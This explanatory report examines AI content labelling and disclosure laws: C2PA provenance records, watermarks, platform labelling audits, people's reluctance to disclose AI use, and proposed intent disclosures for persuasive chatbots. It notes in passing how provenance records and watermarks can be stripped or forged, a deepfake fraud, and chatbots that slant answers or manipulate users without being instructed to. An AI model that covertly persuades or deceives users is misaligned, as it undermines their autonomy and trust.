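Many AI companies and some camera makers use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Suppose an AI tool generates the picture of an ambulance stuck behind cars. The tool writes a short record of what it did and when. It also computes a hash, a string of characters that would change if anyone changed the image. It then signs the record and the hash with the company's secret key.

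A viewer's software can check the signature with a matching public key and recompute the hash. If someone has altered the image or the record, the check fails. If the check succeeds, the viewer knows which company signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not whether the caption is true.

According to TechInformed, the C2PA standard makes tampering evident, but the embedded record can still be removed. A file whose record someone has deleted looks just like a file that never had one.

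Watermarks are meant to solve this problem. A watermark is a pattern spread through the image itself that people cannot see but a detector can find. It can also lead the detector to a copy of the signed record stored elsewhere. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that screenshots, file compression and ordinary editing programs can remove watermarks fairly easily.

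People can forge watermarks too. Someone can feed a real photograph into an AI system and get back the same picture with a watermark. This would increase the liar's dividend, because the verification tool would seem to support a politician who called genuine footage fake.

### How much AI content ends up with a label

An AI image gets a visible label only if the generator adds a provenance record, the record survives editing and uploading, and the platform reads it and displays a label. If 80% of AI images start with a record, 70% of those keep it, and platforms display 60% of the surviving records, about 34% of AI images would be labelled (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6). If 35% of viewers notice a label, as in the German study of nutrition texts, a viewer would notice a label on about 12% of the AI images they see.

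Those first three figures are invented, but the result is close to what an audit found. In October 2025 the publication Indicator reported that it had posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and that the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. In the same month, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it did so in the description.

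On the German figures, labels lower average belief in synthetic images once more than 17% of those images are labelled, despite the implied authenticity effect. A rate of 30% is above that threshold, but the testers were not trying to avoid labels, so the rate for harmful fakes is probably lower. Both tests took place before the European and Californian rules applied, and coverage may have improved since.

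### Why people keep quiet about using AI

When software doesn't add a label automatically, disclosure depends on people admitting that they used AI, and they have a good reason not to. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Students' trust in a professor who disclosed using AI for grading fell by about 16%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who disclosed using it fell by about 20%.

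Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use. Honesty is therefore the better choice for someone who is sure to be found out. For everyone else, silence costs less trust on average if:

chance of exposure < loss of trust from disclosing ÷ loss of trust from exposure

If a designer would lose 20 points of trust by disclosing her use of AI and 30 by being found out, she does better by staying silent unless the chance of being found out is above two thirds. The real chance is usually much lower, because software for detecting AI-written text is unreliable.

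Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people descriptions of imaginary reading and writing situations. People taking the reader's perspective were more likely to think AI disclosure was necessary than people taking the writer's.

When a writer had let the AI take the lead, readers were more likely to want disclosure, but this made writers less likely to think it necessary. A resident who steers the AI through every paragraph of her letter may therefore be more willing to mention it than one who types "write something about buses" and sends the result. The study measured opinions about imaginary cases, so it doesn't show what writers would do. But Fang and colleagues also cite research in which students disguised their AI use by changing the text's tone and style before handing it in.

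If the writers who disclose AI use are mostly the careful ones, a label becomes a poor guide to how much of the thinking an AI did. Readers may then trust those writers less and give writers who don't disclose the benefit of the doubt.

### Do labels make people drop their guard?

Some critics argue that labels do harm by giving false reassurance, leading users or regulators to believe that a notice protects people when it does not. The usual evidence for this effect on users comes from privacy research. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein found that people revealed more sensitive information when they felt more in control of its release, even if this increased their actual exposure.

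In one of their experiments, students answered questions for an online profile. They were less willing to answer when the researchers said they would publish a random half of the profiles than when they said they would publish all of them. Random selection made publication less likely, but it also made the students feel less in control. By making people feel more in control, a privacy setting can therefore lead them to take more risks than they would without it.

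An AI label could work the same way if people took it as a sign that someone was supervising the chatbot. The best direct evidence gives this idea little support. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the identity label raised people's ratings of the chatbot's warmth by 1.35 points on a 100-point scale (90% interval −0.96 to 3.65). It changed how manipulative they found the conversation by only 0.05 points on a 7-point scale (90% interval −0.13 to 0.22). The label also did not make them measurably easier to persuade.

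Participants' awareness of being persuaded was 0.14 points lower with the label, as we would expect if the label gave false reassurance. But the difference was not significant, and the interval runs from a fall of 0.32 to a rise of 0.03. The researchers also didn't ask people whether they felt protected, and studied only a single conversation.

For images, the implied authenticity effect comes closer to false reassurance, but nobody seems to have tested for it with chatbots or phone calls. If a law makes companies identify their automated callers, people may start to assume that any caller who doesn't mention AI is human, which would help fraudsters. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of participants about the law, then having an AI that doesn't identify itself call all of them.

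### Does disclosure let companies off the hook?

Another worry is that a company can show a notice and then blame users for ignoring it. Moral licensing among human advisers supports part of this worry. So does a hypothetical scenario from Steffel and colleagues, in which tenants judged a landlord's conduct more ethical when he explained his default in advance.

Other results suggest the opposite. People who disclose using AI are trusted less than those who keep quiet about it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the intent disclosure made people judge the campaign more harshly, but the identity label did not. Disclosing something people dislike apparently does not make them much more forgiving.

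None of these studies answers the question directly, because their comparison groups did not know what the discloser had done. In a better test, all participants would learn that a chatbot had misled a customer, and a random half would also learn that the chatbot had displayed a notice. They would then decide how much compensation the company should pay. If the notice reduced the award, the notice would be shielding the company from blame.

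As written, the law gives companies that label their AI less protection than critics fear. The labelling rules in Article 50 of the AI Act do not replace the Act's rules for high-risk systems or other transparency duties. The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and a company cannot escape the ban by adding a label. It is still unclear how much weight judges will give to a notice when a harmed user sues.

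### Do labels replace stronger rules?

Lawmakers may also feel that they have dealt with AI persuasion once they have passed a labelling law. The closest evidence comes from climate policy. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that support for a carbon tax was lower when people could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in green energy by default, although the nudge would achieve much less than the tax. One of the six experiments involved people who worked in policymaking.

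Like the green default, labels are cheap and few people object to them. SB 1000, for example, had no registered opposition when the Assembly committee considered it. But Hagmann and his co-authors found that support for the tax no longer fell when they told people how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Accurate reports of what identity labels fail to do may therefore help preserve support for stronger proposals.

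Recent laws do not show that labels have displaced other measures. The EU banned manipulative AI in the same Act that contains Article 50. In the session that revised its labelling law, California also required independent child safety audits for companion chatbots and let children sue over harm from these chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But nobody can observe which laws would have passed if labels had not been an option, so the claim that labels weaken AI regulation remains conjecture, with some support from a different field.

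### Reasons to disclose that don't depend on persuasion

Defenders of labels can accept that an identity label changes few minds and still want one. Some people don't want to discuss politics or their health with a machine, and they can't refuse if they don't know they are talking to one. The customers who hung up on the loan chatbot made that choice, whether or not the loan would have been good for them. Fang and colleagues cite a survey of over 6,000 people in which 93.8% of news readers wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. A label gives readers that information even if it doesn't change their opinions.

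Labels and records can also help against fraud, which is a different problem from persuasion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a company that lost $25.6 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. Knowing that the "chief financial officer" was synthetic would have exposed the fraud. The criminals would not have labelled the deepfakes, but if the software that makes them automatically adds a hidden mark, a video-calling program could detect it and warn the user. This works only if the criminals use a tool that adds marks and don't remove them.

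Hidden records could also help researchers and investigators. California's rules require a free checking tool that other software can connect to, so researchers could check thousands of images and estimate how many come from a particular company's system. An investigator could use the time, system name and unique identifier in each record to link images from the same campaign. But to protect privacy, the required record names the company that made the AI, not the person who used it. It would lead the investigator to that company, which may not know who its customer was.

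A labelling rule is also easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation, because a regulator can check whether a notice was on the screen without proving that anyone changed their mind. Regulators may therefore be tempted to concentrate on missing labels. The Commission already plans to focus its enforcement on whether companies that signed the code of practice keep to it.

Disclosure also has drawbacks unrelated to persuasion. People with motor neurone disease or cerebral palsy may speak through an AI voice. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, told the committee that labelling this speech as AI-generated could misrepresent a person's own words and reveal a disability. SB 1000 therefore postpones the rules for such tools until 2029.

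### Making companies disclose what a chatbot is trying to do

Intent disclosures reduced persuasion where identity labels did not, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding intent disclosures to identity labels. Under their proposal, which is modelled on the rules for political adverts, a campaign chatbot would have to show that it is an AI, which position it argues for and what instructions it has.

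Their experiment gives some practical support for the idea. They found no sign that the notice worked differently on people who already favoured the policy, so one wording might serve everyone. The notice also reduced persuasion both on topics where people were easy to persuade and on topics where they were harder to persuade. But the evidence for this notice comes from one chatbot with one persuasive style.

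The notice is reliable only if the company that writes it is honest, so somebody has to check it. A regulator could require operators to file a dated copy of a chatbot's instructions. It could then compare the instructions with the notice and question the live chatbot to see whether it behaves as they suggest. California, Connecticut and Virginia now have laws that recognise independent organisations for verifying AI systems, according to WilmerHale. These organisations might do this work, although a law would first have to require them to check intent. They would also need safeguards against the usual weakness of private auditing, which is that the inspected company chooses and pays its inspector.

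Defining intent is harder, because a chatbot can slant its answers or become more persuasive without being instructed to. A law could define intent in at least three ways.

| What counts as intent | What an auditor examines | What goes wrong in the bus-lane case |
|---|---|---|
| A written instruction to persuade | The chatbot's instructions | The company trains the model on its own leaflets and writes no instruction |
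| Any goal the operator pursued in building or choosing the chatbot | Also training data, product tests and internal emails | The model favours buses because of its original developer's training, and the operator never noticed |
| A measurable effect on users' views | Experiments with users | A chatbot that gives accurate facts also counts, if the facts favour the bus lane |

The first definition is easy to enforce but also to evade. The second would cover a company that selects for persuasiveness without asking for it, but the auditor would need access to internal documents and time to read them. The third does not require intent, and has a precedent in the AI Act's ban on manipulation, which applies to systems that distort behaviour, whether that is their objective or only their effect.

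Measuring a chatbot's effects would be expensive. If answers varied as much as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an auditor comparing the chatbot with a neutral alternative would need about 670 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point shift. That is affordable for a campaign about one bus lane but hardly possible for a general assistant that discusses thousands of subjects and changes every few months. People would also disagree about which alternative was neutral.

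Such an audit could still produce a more useful notice than any in the table at the start of this report. A notice such as "In tests, this chatbot moved people 12 points towards supporting the bus lane" would give readers the size and direction of the influence, but not how much of it came from good arguments. A chatbot that corrects false beliefs would need the same notice, and the experiment on economic beliefs suggests that some of its users would then keep their mistaken beliefs. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise a similar concern about governments, which might want to use chatbots to inform people but would lose support by disclosing that they aim to persuade.

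A law could avoid some of these problems by starting with chatbots that someone pays for or instructs to promote a product, candidate or policy. These chatbots have an identifiable sponsor and usually a written instruction. Published test results could still cover unintended bias in general assistants, since there is no intent behind that bias for anyone to disclose.

Even a narrow law would change who uses persuasive chatbots. Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU before Regulation 2024/900 took full effect in October 2025, complaining that its requirements were unworkable. Honest campaigns might likewise give up chatbots if a mandatory notice halves the chatbots' effect and damages the campaigns' reputation. Foreign influence operations and fraudsters would carry on using chatbots without a notice, and a regulator would have to find them before it could audit them.
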